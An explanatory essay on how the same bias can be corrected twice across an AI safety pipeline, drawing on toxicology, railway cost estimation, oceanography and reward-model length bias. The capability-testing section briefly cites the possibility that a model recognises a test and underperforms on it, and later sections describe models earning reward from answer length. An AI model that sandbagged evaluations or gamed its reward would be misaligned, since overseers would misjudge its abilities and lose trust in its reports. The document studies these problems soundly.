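# Double-counted corrections: when a known bias is adjusted at several layers of an AI safety pipeline

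## How the same bias gets corrected twice

A correction is an adjustment meant to remove an error whose direction is known. In AI safety work, trainers keep a model from earning credit for padded answers, testers allow for ability that a test failed to bring out, and policy staff tighten limits because they expect test scores to be too low. A *double-counted correction* occurs when two of these groups adjust for the same bias and the second sizes its adjustment as if the first had made none. The usual result is *overcorrection*, in which the adjustments add up to more than the bias and the error changes sign.

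These adjustments happen along a *safety pipeline*, the chain of steps that runs from training data through testing to thresholds, forecasts and decisions. Each step at which someone can adjust a number or a decision is a *layer*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* favours several layers of protection against AI harms, so that nobody depends too heavily on one. Adding a protection leaves the existing ones unchanged, but a second correction changes the number that the first one produced.

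Few published accounts describe double counting in working AI pipelines. Pesticide regulators, railway economists and oceanographers have described the problem, or the conditions for it, in more detail.

### One model, from training to decision

Imagine a developer that wants to release a new model and worries that it may be too good at breaking into computer networks.

During training, human raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers. The main model then learns to write answers that score well. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers also use reward models to pick the best of several answers and to filter data. A flawed score can therefore affect several stages of the pipeline. A familiar flaw is *length bias*, a preference for longer answers beyond what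 their quality justifies. The training team in the example corrects for this by subtracting a little from the score for every extra word.

A *capability test* is a set of tasks that measures what a model can do. In this example, the model completes 40 of 100 break-in tasks but would complete 50 with better prompts and tools. *Elicitation* is the effort to make a model show its full ability, and *under-elicitation* is testing that leaves part of that ability unseen. Poor prompts are one cause. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) raises another possibility, that a model recognises a test and underperforms on it. The testers know that their scores run low, so they add 10 points and report 50.

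The model has also crossed a *compute threshold*, an amount of training computation above which extra rules or checks apply. Computation is a rough measure of ability. Because training methods improve, the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year, and policy staff may adjust the threshold for that too.

Finally, the developer wants a *combined forecast*, which merges several people's estimates into one. Ten forecasters put the chance of a serious break-in at 20% on average. Such averages tend to be too close to 50%, so an analyst *extremizes* the figure, moving it further from 50%, to 12%. Some combined forecasts use a median instead. In a forecasting tournament that Hadshar describes in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the median estimate of training spending in 2024 was $35 million among practised forecasters and $60 million among experts.

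The board's safety policy originally barred the release of any model able to complete 55 of the tasks. The policy staff had also heard that tests underestimate what models can do, so they lowered the limit to 45. The reported score of 50 is above 45, so the board blocks the release, although the model's real ability of 50 is below the danger point of 55. With either adjustment alone, the board would have compared 50 with 55 or 40 with 45 and made the right decision. With both, it treats the model as if it could complete 60 tasks. The board is unlikely to notice the double correction, because one team raised a score and the other lowered a limit.

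### The arithmetic

Let *t* be the true value and *b* the bias, so that the measurement is *t + b*. One layer subtracts a correction *c1* and a later layer subtracts *c2*. The remaining error is

*b − c1 − c2*

In the example, *b* is −10 because test scores come out ten points low, and subtracting −10 means adding 10. The result depends mostly on which data the second team uses to work out its correction. If both teams study raw scores, each finds the whole bias, so *c1* and *c2* both equal *b* and the remaining error is *−b*. This error is as large as with no correction, but in the opposite direction. If the second team studies scores that already include the first correction, it finds only the *residual bias*, *b − c1*, and subtracting that leaves an error near zero.

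| Second correction | Points added first | Points added second | Final score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no first correction either | 0 | 0 | 40 | −10 |
| Fitted to raw scores | 10 | 10 | 60 | +10 |
| Fitted to corrected scores | 10 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Fitted to corrected scores after a timid first correction | 6 | 4 | 50 | 0 |
| Fitted to raw scores, for part of the bias only | 10 | 4 | 54 | +4 |

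Fitting the second correction to already corrected data can even repair a bad first correction. If the testers had added 14 points instead of 6, the second team would have found that this was 4 too many and subtracted them. This method requires some cases in which the second team knows the model's real ability, and the result holds only while the first correction stays the same. If the testers later raise their correction from 6 points to 10 and nobody refits the second one, it will still add 4 points that are no longer needed.

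Astronomers design their software so that one correction doesn't repeat another. A camera records a faint signal even in the dark, and *AutoWISP* (2025) describes a pipeline that removes it in two steps. The software first subtracts a smooth estimate of this signal from each raw image, using parts of the detector that receive no light. It then subtracts a "master" frame, which records the remaining dark signal at each pixel. The second step doesn't repeat the first because the software builds the master from frames that have already had the smooth estimate removed, so the master captures only the differences between pixels.

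Two teams' corrections may also overlap only in part. Suppose a score is ten points too low, six because of weak prompts and four because of missing tools. The testers correct for both, and the policy staff, who have only heard about the tools, add another four points. The score is now four points too high because both teams corrected for the missing tools, but it is still more accurate than the raw score. In general, two corrections in the right direction are better than none as long as their sum is less than twice the bias.

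Overlapping effects are harder to separate when their causes tend to occur together. Dixon (2021), in *Biases from Non-Simultaneous Regression with Correlated Covariates*, describes a case from cosmology in which researchers adjust measurements of exploding stars for one property, then use what is left over to adjust for the mass of the host galaxy. Fitting both effects at once recovers the true size of each on average. Fitting them one after the other makes the first correction too large, by an amount that grows with the correlation. In a simple case with two straight-line effects of size 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the first fit gives 1.5 and the second 0.75. Fitting the second correction to already corrected data therefore prevents simple double counting, but it does not divide the effect correctly between correlated causes.

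Many adjustments multiply an estimate instead of adding to it. An *uplift factor*, for instance, multiplies a measured capability to allow for what better elicitation would add. Suppose a model can do six-hour tasks, but a test credits it with only two-hour tasks. Applying an uplift factor of 3 once corrects the estimate. Applying it twice gives 18 hours, which is three times too high. The raw figure was three times too low, so the error is the same size as a ratio, but in hours it has grown from 4 to 12.

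British railway budgets show how much double-counting a correction can inflate an estimate. In *Optimism Bias Study*, De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues used data on 2,050 projects to work out how much planners should add to cost estimates that tend to be too low. For a raw estimate at the earliest stages, they arrived at 64%. But Network Rail, which runs the tracks, typically adds its own risk allowance of 60% at the first stage and 40% at the second. Estimates that already included those allowances needed only another 3% and 17%, respectively. For a first-stage project with a raw estimate of £100 million, Network Rail's figure would be £160 million and the expected cost about £165 million. A planner who mistook the £160 million for a raw estimate and added 64% would arrive at £262 million.

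That last step is arithmetic, and De Reyck and colleagues did not report that anyone had taken it. Their 64% also assumes that Network Rail's planners had followed the guidelines on average. They needed this assumption to work back to the raw estimates because Network Rail had not recorded its allowances separately.

### Four situations that look alike

Two adjustments in the same direction don't prove that a correction was double-counted. They can arise in four ways, and the remedy for one can do harm in another.

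A true double count applies two corrections to one bias. The US Environmental Protection Agency risked this after 1996, when Congress told it to apply an extra tenfold margin for infants and children in setting limits on pesticide residues. The agency already applied its own factor when a key safety study was missing. *Determination of the Appropriate FQPA Safety Factor(s)*, a draft EPA policy from 1999, treats a second factor for the same missing study as unjustified double-counting. If both factors were 10, one missing study would cut the permitted dose a hundredfold.

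Correcting two different biases can look as excessive as correcting the same bias twice. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) describes the standard method in toxicology, which starts from a dose that did no visible harm to animals. Toxicologists commonly divide that dose by 10 because people may be more sensitive than animals, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. They may divide again if the studies were short or incomplete. According to FEMA, the US emergency management agency, the combined factor in EPA assessments runs from 10 to 3,000. A large combined factor doesn't show that a bias was corrected twice, since each factor may cover a different gap.

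The same bias can also be corrected twice inside a reward model. *CoLD* (2025) combines a penalty on the number of tokens (word fragments) in a reasoning step with a learned estimate of how much credit a wordy style earns. The two are meant to complement each other. But wordy phrasing makes a step longer, so two teams that fitted these corrections separately could easily remove some of the same effect twice.

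A correction can be followed by a *safety margin*, extra distance from a limit to allow for uncertainty in the estimate, without counting the bias twice. The US standards institute NIST distinguishes a systematic error from the uncertainty that remains because nobody knows the required correction exactly. Suppose the testers add 10 points because tests run low, but their evidence fits any bias from 7 to 13. The policy staff may sensibly lower the limit by 3 in case the true figure is 13. If they instead lower it by 10 because tests run low, they repeat the testers' correction.

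Developers do not always make clear in their policies which of these they intend. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that may test more often, or move its alert threshold, if "our safety buffer is no longer adequate". The reviewers thought the buffer probably allowed for tests that underestimate future capabilities, and wanted the developer to say so explicitly. Such wording allows a double count, though it does not show that one took place.

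In the remaining case, several different inputs are each given cautious values. When EPA staff lack data on how much of a pesticide passes through the skin, they often assume that all of it does. When they lack data on residues in food at the point of sale, they assume the legal maximum. These assumptions don't correct the same thing twice, but combining them may still make the estimate far too cautious. This result is known as *compounded conservatism* and is described by different mathematics.

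The four are easiest to tell apart before the adjustments are combined. Clausen and Cantwell observe that once someone has multiplied several factors into one, it is hard to say whether the product belongs to the estimate of a risk or to the decision about it.

### How double counting arises

Separate teams are the obvious cause of double correction. The EPA draft describes two ways it can happen. Staff can use one concern to justify two factors, or they can address the same issue at more than one stage of an assessment. In the second case, each stage may look reasonable on its own. Pesticide staff first assess how toxic a substance is and how much of it people are exposed to, then allow for "residual uncertainties" at the end. That last allowance is sound only if they know what the earlier stages already covered.

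Clausen and Cantwell describe safety factors that people have adjusted little by little over many years, in response to events and new research, until the reasons for the present value are partly lost. They compare this to looking for the top of a hill blindfolded, feeling for the next step up and forgetting the previous ones. A team that inherits such a factor cannot tell whether a newer method has made it redundant.

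Reward models are a likely place for this to happen. Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model favoured long answers, while several newer ones marked long correct answers down. The makers of the newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for length. A length penalty that suited the older model would worsen the newer models' bias against long answers. Fein and colleagues observed the overcorrection, but adding the old penalty on top of it is a hypothetical, though an easy mistake to make.

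Published figures can contain a correction that their users do not notice. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool, adjusts the physical computation available for training to account for better algorithms, which gives "effective" computation. An analyst who mistakes the effective figure for the physical one and adjusts it again for better algorithms counts the same progress twice.

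A rule can cause a bias to be corrected twice even when everyone involved foresees the overlap. Congress set the default children's factor at 10, and EPA may use a different figure only if reliable data show that it is safe. This kind of default stays the same even if an earlier step has already corrected part of the problem. EPA acknowledged a "large degree of overlap" between the new factor and its traditional ones, and addressed it by interpreting the law so that the traditional factor for missing studies counts as part of the new one.

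### The mirror failure

The same lack of communication can leave a bias uncorrected when each team tries to avoid correcting it twice. Suppose the developer's next model can complete 60 tasks, but the test shows only 50. The testers report 50 because they believe the policy staff have lowered the limit. The policy staff keep the limit at 55 because they believe the testers adjust their scores. The board compares 50 with 55 and releases a model that its own policy was meant to stop.

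Oceanographers have faced both failures in a single archive. Ships measure sea temperature with expendable probes, and a formula calculates each probe's depth from the time since it hit the water. In the 1990s researchers established that the manufacturers' formula underestimated depth, and recommended multiplying the old depths by 1.0336. They also asked data providers not to adopt the new formula until there was a way to record which formula had produced each reading. A reviewer quoted in *Changing Expendable Bathythermograph Fall Rates* (Wijffels, Willis and colleagues, 2008) complained that many providers adopted it at once anyway. The archives ended up with a mix of corrected and uncorrected readings, some of them unlabeled.

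If the factor is right, a probe at 500 metres appears at 484 metres under the old formula. An analyst who corrects that reading twice puts the probe at 517 metres, while one who wrongly assumes that the provider has already corrected it leaves it at 484. The analyst cannot tell from the reading alone which mistake they are about to make.

Data centres have settled on different answers. Wijffels and colleagues applied the factor both to probes that the archive had marked for correction and to probes of unknown type, which risks correcting some readings twice. The policy in *XBT Fall Rate Discussion*, from NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, is to correct a reading only after checking that no science centre has already done so, and to leave it alone when there is too little information. This risks missing some readings that need correction. NOAA's *Application of corrections to original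 XBT data* describes a calculation of the heat in the world's oceans in which researchers left out every reading from 1996 onwards that lacked a record of its depth formula. This avoided both errors but discarded data.

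## Three views on overlapping precautions

Regulators and engineers who deal with chemicals, waste sites and nuclear plants have argued for decades about estimates in which several steps each err towards safety. Their dispute suggests three positions on the earlier example, in which the testers added 10 points to a score because tests run low and the policy staff lowered the limit by 10 for the same reason. Supporters of *layered caution* would keep both adjustments, because releasing a dangerous model does more harm than delaying a safe one and either team may fail to make its adjustment. Supporters of a *single margin* would have the testers report their best estimate and its uncertainty, then let the board set the safety margin. Supporters of *residual correction* would let both teams correct, but the policy staff would adjust only for the bias they still found in the scores after the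 testers had raised them.

### Layered caution

In 1994 a committee of the US National Research Council reported on how EPA estimates how dangerous air pollutants are. Where evidence is missing, the agency uses *defaults*, standard assumptions that it keeps until someone shows that another fits better. The committee could not agree on how to choose them, so its report included two opposing appendices. In one, *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, the risk researcher Adam Finkel argued for the members who favoured caution. He proposed that EPA first find out which assumptions knowledgeable scientists consider plausible, then adopt the one that tends to give the highest estimate of risk.

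Finkel's main argument is that underestimating a risk is worse than overestimating it. If an agency overestimates a risk, people spend more on safety than they would if they knew the truth, but if it underestimates the risk, people fall ill or die. Industry critics had compared EPA's estimates to inflated predictions of the taxi time to Dulles Airport, and Finkel used the same example to defend erring on the high side. A traveller would rather arrive ten minutes early than ten minutes late, so if she doesn't know whether she will meet a 20-minute queue or none at all, she will allow for the full 20 minutes rather than something in between. Finkel added that this reasoning sets no price on a life and only favours overestimates over underestimates where uncertainty makes error unavoidable.

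An older version of the argument gives a rule for when to act. According to Whipple's *Dealing With Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, Talbot Page proposed in 1978 that regulators weigh the harm and probability of missing a danger against the harm and probability of a false alarm. If a missed danger does *r* times as much harm as a false alarm, regulation is justified when the probability of danger is above 1/(1 + *r*). That threshold is 50% if the harms are equal and just under 5% if a missed danger does 20 times as much harm. Page thought that environmental risks typically combine modest benefits with catastrophic harms, so that a reasonable doubt about safety could justify action.

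Cautious assumptions may also make up for what an estimate leaves out. Finkel pointed out in 1989 that assessors commonly ignored chemicals that people inhale from hot water in the shower, and assumed that people differ in their susceptibility to cancer as little as inbred laboratory rodents do. Researchers could directly compare predictions from animals with actual cancers in people for only about two dozen substances. One research group found that the cautious methods agreed fairly well with the human figures on average. If so, removing the caution would have made the estimates too low. The human figures may themselves have understated the danger to everyone else, since they mostly came from small groups of relatively healthy workers.

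The same defence applies to toxicology's default factor of 100, which multiplies a ten for differences between animals and people by a ten for differences among people. Critics often treat each ten as a worst case and the product as extravagant, but defenders reply that toxicologists meant the tens only as adequate allowances. The factor also leaves no room for the combined effect of several chemicals, a purpose that regulators gave up decades ago. Defenders add that nobody can call the factor too cautious without first saying how much protection it should give. Regulators generally accept one extra case of harm per 100,000 to one million people, but nobody can tell whether doses set with the factor achieve this. A later team that trimmed the factor as obvious excess might therefore remove protection that was only just sufficient.

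Overlap also protects against a missed correction. When each team left the correction to the other, the board released a model that scored 50 but could complete 60 tasks. A limit of 45 would have blocked the release, even though the testers had not adjusted the score.

### A single margin

Whipple accepted that leaning towards safety makes sense for a single risk but thought it counterproductive as a general rule. He argued that systematically choosing assumptions that give high risk estimates does not protect health in most situations.

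Regulators have limited money and attention, so they can spend more on one danger only by spending less on another. *The Perils of Prudence*, a 1986 article by Nichols and Zeckhauser, shows how uneven caution can lead them to target the wrong danger. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but assessors overestimate A's danger twofold and B's tenfold. A now looks less than half as dangerous as B. If the regulator bans B and farmers use A as a pesticide instead, the risk goes up.

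Even a correct upper limit can mislead someone choosing between two risks. In another of their examples, one chemical has a known cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 for each year of exposure. A second has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. The second chemical's average risk is 1 in 20,000, half that of the first, so anyone who simply wants to avoid cancer should prefer it. An assessor who looks only at the upper limit will instead rank it as ten times worse.

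Something similar happened when EPA decided in 1985 to tighten its limit on lead in petrol. Critics objected that removing lead would increase benzene, which causes cancer. EPA's staff had estimated the benzene risk by extrapolating from workers who breathed several hundred parts per million down to a few parts per billion. For lead, they counted only effects that studies had documented near current exposures, and their estimate of adult deaths left out women and nonwhite men. The two figures were not comparable, but the mismatch did no harm because even the cautious benzene estimate came to fewer than four cancer cases a year from service stations, while the lead rule might prevent 5,000 deaths.

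Finkel accepted that uneven caution can distort priorities. He suggested keeping the level of caution roughly constant across assessments and producing central estimates for ranking.

The waste of money can be large. In *The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund*, Viscusi and Hamilton (1997) studied 150 sites in Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up hazardous waste. They expected contamination at these sites to cause 731 cancers over thirty years, 652 of them at one site in California. Using EPA's own cautious assumptions about exposure, they calculated a median cost of $384 million per cancer case prevented. Caution contributed to the waste, but so did EPA's practice of basing cleanup decisions on the risk to one exposed person, regardless of how many people lived nearby.

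Supporters of a single margin want assessors to estimate the risk and leave it to officials who answer to the public to decide how much to spend on avoiding it. Nichols and Zeckhauser illustrated this with scientists who think there is a 90% chance that a risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000. The practice they criticised would give an official only the higher figure. They would have the official use the average, about 2 in 100,000. If voters dread cancer more than car crashes, the official can give each cancer death more weight, but the assessor shouldn't inflate the probability to reflect that dread.

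The second appendix, the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*, goes further and argues against relying on any single number. For the airport example, it gives a short forecast: the drive normally takes about 30 minutes, there is a 20% chance that traffic will add 10 to 30 minutes, and the chance that it takes more than an hour is below 5%. The traveller can then choose her own margin. Both appendices include the same objection to Nichols and Zeckhauser, that if a risk is either zero or very high, depending on which of two theories is right, an average alone leaves out what the decision-maker most needs to know.

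Nichols and Zeckhauser also expected officials who learned of the inflated estimates to start discounting them on their own. An official who halves every figure from a cautious department is correcting for its bias, but nobody has measured or recorded that correction. If the department later drops its cautious assumptions and the official keeps halving, the final figure will be too low.

Finkel replied that an official cannot add a sensible margin to a central estimate without knowing how bad things might be, and only someone who has studied the pessimistic models can say. A standard multiplier on every central estimate would give far too much protection against well-understood risks and too little against poorly understood ones. Finkel also warned that many "best estimates" are medians or most likely values, which can fall well below the average. In a sample of 5,000 homes in Pennsylvania,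 a few very high readings pulled the average level of radon, a radioactive gas, up to about 10 picocuries per litre, although only about one home in five exceeded that level.

Much of this objection disappears if assessors report the full range of possible values and their probabilities. Finkel himself recommended such analyses in 1989 so that people could choose the degree of caution openly. But he also warned that they are expensive, hard to explain and open to manipulation by interested parties. The quality of a single margin therefore depends on how well the underlying uncertainty has been described.

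### How caution compounds

Supporters of a single margin rely heavily on compounded conservatism, the build-up of caution when several inputs each lean towards safety. In a simple case from Nichols and Zeckhauser, a risk is the product of five factors and the assessor doubles each one, which makes the result 32 times too high. Assessors rarely double every factor and more often choose a high percentile for each, such as the value exceeded only one time in twenty. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, described how, if the inputs are independent and all set at the same high percentile, their product is at an even higher percentile.

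The size of the effect is easy to derive for *lognormal* inputs, whose logarithms follow the bell-shaped normal curve. Suppose there are *k* independent inputs and the logarithm of each has the same standard deviation, *s*. On a normal curve the 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so each cautious input has a logarithm 1.645*s* above its own middle value. Multiplying the inputs adds their logarithms. The cautious product is therefore above the middle of the combined curve by

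1.645*ks*

The combined curve is narrower than this suggests, because independent inputs seldom run high together. Their variances add up to *ks*², so the standard deviation of the sum is *s*√*k*. Dividing the distance by this standard deviation gives

1.645*ks* / (*s*√*k*) = 1.645√*k*

With two inputs, the combined margin is 2.33 standard deviations, which is the 99.0th percentile. With four, it is 3.29 standard deviations, or the 99.95th percentile, so an assessor who intended to be wrong one time in twenty will be wrong one time in two thousand.

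If the inputs are perfectly correlated, they rise and fall together. The standard deviation of the sum is then *ks*, and the same division gives 1.645 for any number of inputs. The product stays at the 95th percentile, so the precautions don't compound. Partial correlation gives a result in between: four inputs with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair give a product at about the 98th percentile.

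A true double count is different because it involves only one uncertain quantity. Suppose that quantity's 95th percentile is three times its median, and two teams each multiply the median by three. The table compares this case with inputs that have the same spread.

| Situation | Cautious result (median = 1) | True 95th percentile (median = 1) | Percentile of the cautious result |
|---|---|---|---|
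| One input, one factor of 3 | 3 | 3 | 95 |
| Two independent inputs | 9 | 4.7 | 99.0 |
| Four independent inputs | 81 | 9 | 99.95 |
| Two perfectly correlated inputs | 9 | 9 | 95 |
| One input, factor of 3 applied twice | 9 | 3 | 99.95 |

Two perfectly correlated inputs and one input with its factor applied twice both give a cautious result of 9. That figure is justified for the correlated inputs, because their product exceeds nine times its median one time in twenty, but for the single input the second factor covers an uncertainty that doesn't exist. Someone who sees only the 9 can't tell which case produced it.

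The best-known test of the theory comes from Superfund. EPA had chosen a target range for the cancer risk that remains after a cleanup, and had decided that no more than 5–10% of the people potentially exposed should face a higher risk than the target. Assessors therefore needed to estimate exposure at the 90th to 95th percentile. In *The Magnitude of Compounding Conservatisms in Superfund Risk Assessments*, Burmaster and Harris (1993) argued that EPA's guidance made assessors overshoot those percentiles by having them combine too many cautious inputs, which added to the margin EPA had set openly.

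Viscusi and Hamilton reported that assessors typically assumed an adult drinks 2 litres of contaminated groundwater a day, about the 90th percentile, for 30 years, about the 95th. The averages were 1.4 litres and nine years, so these two assumptions alone made the dose almost five times the average. Assessors also used a high estimate of the amount of chemical in the water and an upper limit for its power to cause cancer.

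Almost five times the average may still be close to what EPA intended, since its target was a heavily exposed person. *Quantitative Uncertainty Analysis of Superfund Residential Risk Pathway Models* (Dawoud and Purucker, 1996) collects distributions for the same inputs, using homeowners to represent length of residence. There, 2 litres is at about the 88th percentile and 30 years at about the 93rd. If the two inputs are independent, their product is at about the 97th percentile, and its value is some 28% higher than the true 95th percentile. The overshoot is modest because both inputs are below their 95th percentiles. If both had been at the 95th, their product would have been at about the 99th.

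The largest published figure comes from Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins (1997), who found in *Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments* that EPA's cautious inputs gave risk estimates 27 times higher than average inputs did across 141 Superfund sites. With average inputs, more than 40% of the sites that required a cleanup would have moved into the range where EPA could choose whether to require one. But EPA never aimed for the average, so the factor of 27 includes the margin the agency meant to keep as well as any excess. Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, used a better measure, the cautious result divided by the true value at the intended percentile. In examples from five published analyses, caution compounded dramatically in some cases and much less in others.

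Finkel answered the charge that cautious inputs compound by arguing that some of them are hardly cautious. When a quantity is very uncertain, a few extreme values pull its average far above its median. If one standard deviation is a factor of 10 in either direction, the average is 14 times the median and the 90th percentile is 19 times the median. At a factor of 25, the average almost reaches the 95th percentile. A chain of such inputs would then give roughly the average risk, and even someone with no preference between overestimating and underestimating risk should use at least the average.

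The mathematics behind Finkel's defence is right, but the defence requires very uncertain inputs. For a lognormal input, the average reaches the 95th percentile only when one standard deviation is a factor of about 27. At a factor of 10, four inputs at their 95th percentiles still multiply to about 94 times the average. The defence therefore works for inputs that scientists barely understand, such as the effect of tiny doses, but not for something like daily water intake.

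### Residual correction

Both appendices allowed evidence to replace assumptions over time, but they differed on how strong the evidence had to be. The appendix on making full use of science gave formaldehyde as an example. EPA's default method put the upper limit on cancer risk at 0.016 for air containing one part per million of formaldehyde. Scientists then measured how much formaldehyde penetrates the tissue where tumours might start. Data from rats lowered the limit to 0.0028, and data from monkeys lowered it to 0.00033, about one forty-eighth of the original.

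A change like this affects everyone who uses the figure later. An official might always have divided the default figure by 10 because the method was known to be cautious. Dividing the original 0.016 gives 0.0016, which is still above the later estimate. If the official keeps dividing by 10 after the monkey data arrive, the result is 0.000033, a tenth of what the data support. Under residual correction, the official would work out a new divisor from the new figures and might find that none was needed.

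This approach aims to keep the benefits of several layers without repeating the same correction. Teams near the end of a pipeline often see errors that earlier teams cannot, which is a reason to let them make corrections. In the British railway study, the small additions to budgets that already contained an allowance were corrections of this kind. But this approach has three requirements that the other two largely do not.

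The order of the layers has to stay fixed. Suppose testers add 10 points to a score of 40 and an analyst then raises the result by 10%, to 55. If the analyst goes first, the same two adjustments give 54. The one-point difference hardly matters, but the analyst fitted the 10% increase to scores that already included the testers' 10 points, so the fit no longer applies once the order changes.

The teams also need shared records. EPA's treatment of the solvent methylene chloride shows what can happen without them. The agency's default model used cautious inputs. Finkel's appendix describes how a newer model replaced it with inputs that were central estimates or of unknown caution, so the level of caution may have changed abruptly along with the science. EPA lowered its official estimate of the chemical's potency by a factor of 9. According to Finkel's 1989 article, government researchers found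 that an estimate at the 95th percentile might have required raising the old estimate by a factor of 1.5. Anyone who assumed that the new figure was still at the 95th percentile could have been wrong by a factor of more than 13.

Finally, someone must have enough cases in which the truth is known. The two dozen substances with both human and animal data show how hard that can be. Suppose predictions for individual substances are typically wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction. Averaging over 24 of them would estimate the overall bias only to within a factor of about 2.5 either way. A team could not tell a remaining twofold bias from none, and might add an unnecessary correction.

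A later layer can also go wrong without making any correction of its own, if it uses cautious figures as though they were best estimates. *Understanding Relative Risk* (El-Shanawany, 2014) works through an invented example from nuclear safety. A plant has two independent safety barriers. The best estimate is that each fails one time in 1,000 when needed, but the analyst cautiously enters one time in 100. With both barriers in service, the estimated chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000 using the cautious figures and 1 in a million using the best estimates. So far, the caution has only overstated the risk.

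The plant then takes one barrier out of service for maintenance, and the operators want to know how much the risk goes up. It rises 100-fold on the cautious figures and 1,000-fold on the best estimates. Losing the barrier seems to matter less on the cautious figures because the analyst had assumed it was unreliable. If maintenance lasts 12 hours a year, those hours account for 12% of the year's risk on the cautious figures, but 58% on the best estimates. An operator using the cautious figures could easily conclude that maintenance deserves little attention.

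El-Shanawany recommended using best estimates with a full description of their uncertainty, which supports the single margin. Residual correction could also work if the person making the comparison knew that each barrier's failure rate was ten times too high and divided it by 10 first. El-Shanawany also disputed that cautious inputs make up for missing ones. The world's reactors had suffered at least three severe accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years. He took this as a strong indication that risk models may leave out important dangers, though he granted that the comparison is crude. He thought cautious figures for the known dangers make it easier to believe that the total is cautious too, and to stop looking for dangers the models omit.

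### Where the views part

The disagreement is partly about whether overlapping adjustments have the same cause. Toxicologists' two factors of ten cover different gaps, so neither can replace the other. Supporters of layered caution usually have cases like this in mind. In the board's case, both adjustments exist because test scores run low, so the second is justified only in case the first is lost. The sizes of the adjustments don't show which case applies, so someone has to ask each team why it made its adjustment.

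People also disagree about whether corrections remove only bias. In Finkel's example, 5 of 50 rats in an experiment develop tumours, which suggests a risk of 10%. But if the true risk were 20%, the experiment would still produce five or fewer tumours about one time in twenty. An assessor who uses a figure higher than 10% is allowing for the chance that the sample understates the risk, and a later team that "corrects" the figure back to 10% removes a safety margin. Other cautious assumptions are wrong in a known direction, such as the assumption, described by Nichols and Zeckhauser, that people spend their whole lives at the most polluted spot and never go indoors. An AI developer's margin could likewise allow for chance or correct for weak testing, and only a correction for weak testing can duplicate an adjustment the testers already made.

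The three approaches differ in how much later layers need to be told about earlier adjustments. Nichols and Zeckhauser reported that EPA's administrator and political deputies usually saw only the upper limit of the plausible estimates, and rarely the range or the most likely one. Officials in that position cannot choose a single margin or make a residual correction, because they cannot tell how much margin the figure already contains. Layered caution needs the least communication, which helps to explain why it persists in large organisations, but it leaves nobody knowing how cautious the final figure is.

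The remaining difference is about what each kind of error costs, and here the insurance argument can be put to a test. Suppose a score is 10 points too low and the first team usually corrects it in full, but with probability *q* it fails to. Suppose also that the harm grows in proportion to the error, and that a point too low costs *r* times as much as a point too high. Without a second correction, the expected cost is 10*rq*. A second full correction removes that cost, but makes the score 10 points too high whenever the first team has done its job, at an expected cost of 10(1 − *q*). The second correction is worth having only if

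*r* > (1 − *q*)/*q*

If the first team forgets its correction one time in ten, overlap is justified only if a point too low is more than nine times as bad as a point too high. If the team forgets half the time, a point too low only has to be worse than a point too high. Better records weaken the case for overlap because they make a forgotten correction less likely. If they reduce the chance to one in a hundred, a point too low has to be more than 99 times as bad.

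## Reward models: how much of the length effect is bias?

The dispute over cautious risk estimates was partly about whether corrections remove only bias. Length bias in reward models is a good test case because researchers have measured it often and corrected it at almost every step of training. Most of these corrections assume that length is unrelated to quality and treat any extra reward for a longer answer as an error. But people sometimes prefer a longer answer because it explains more. Removing the whole effect then removes a real preference too, and a second correction makes the error larger.

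### How researchers found the bias

When developers began training language models on reward models' scores, the answers grew longer, and most researchers dismissed this as a quirk of the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined how much of the apparent improvement came from length. They used questions with human ratings from a dataset called WebGPT, technical questions with upvotes, and machine-generated conversations. On WebGPT, training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared only answers of similar length from before and after training, 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, 27% on the conversations and 53% on the technical questions.

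Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. Automated judges preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, against 58% for a model trained on the real reward model. On the conversations, the length rule did slightly better, at 64% against 63%. A crude rule could therefore reproduce most of the measured progress. Singhal and colleagues acknowledged that the judges may have favoured long answers themselves, so it is unclear whether the answers improved.

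*Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which reward models scored the same pairs of answers after the question was replaced with an unrelated one or with the words "empty prompt". The models still preferred the same answer more than 85% of the time, and their scores rose steeply with length whichever prompt was used. Some of that stable preference could be for clear writing, but little of it can depend on whether the answer fits the question.

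### Where developers correct it

Developers can correct length bias in the preference data, while training the reward model, in the trained reward model's scores, during reinforcement learning, or when they evaluate the final model.

The simplest way to correct the data is to balance it, so that the shorter answer is preferred as often as the longer one. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, went further by varying length and content separately. They took 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer and had a language model write new versions of the answers. Some versions changed the length but kept the meaning, and others kept the length but made the content worse. They counted a pair as biased if more than half of the changes in length alone reversed a reward model's choice, and 47% of pairs met this test. They sometimes then cut the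 long answer to the length of its rival and labelled the rival as better. They retrained the reward model on about 412,000 comparisons of both kinds. The new labels relied on the reward model's own reversals, not fresh human judgements.

*ODIN* (2024) corrects the bias during reward model training. The model gives each answer two scores and is trained so that their sum predicts which answer people preferred. The training objective also pushes one score to track length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. Developers then discard the length score and use only the other for reinforcement learning.

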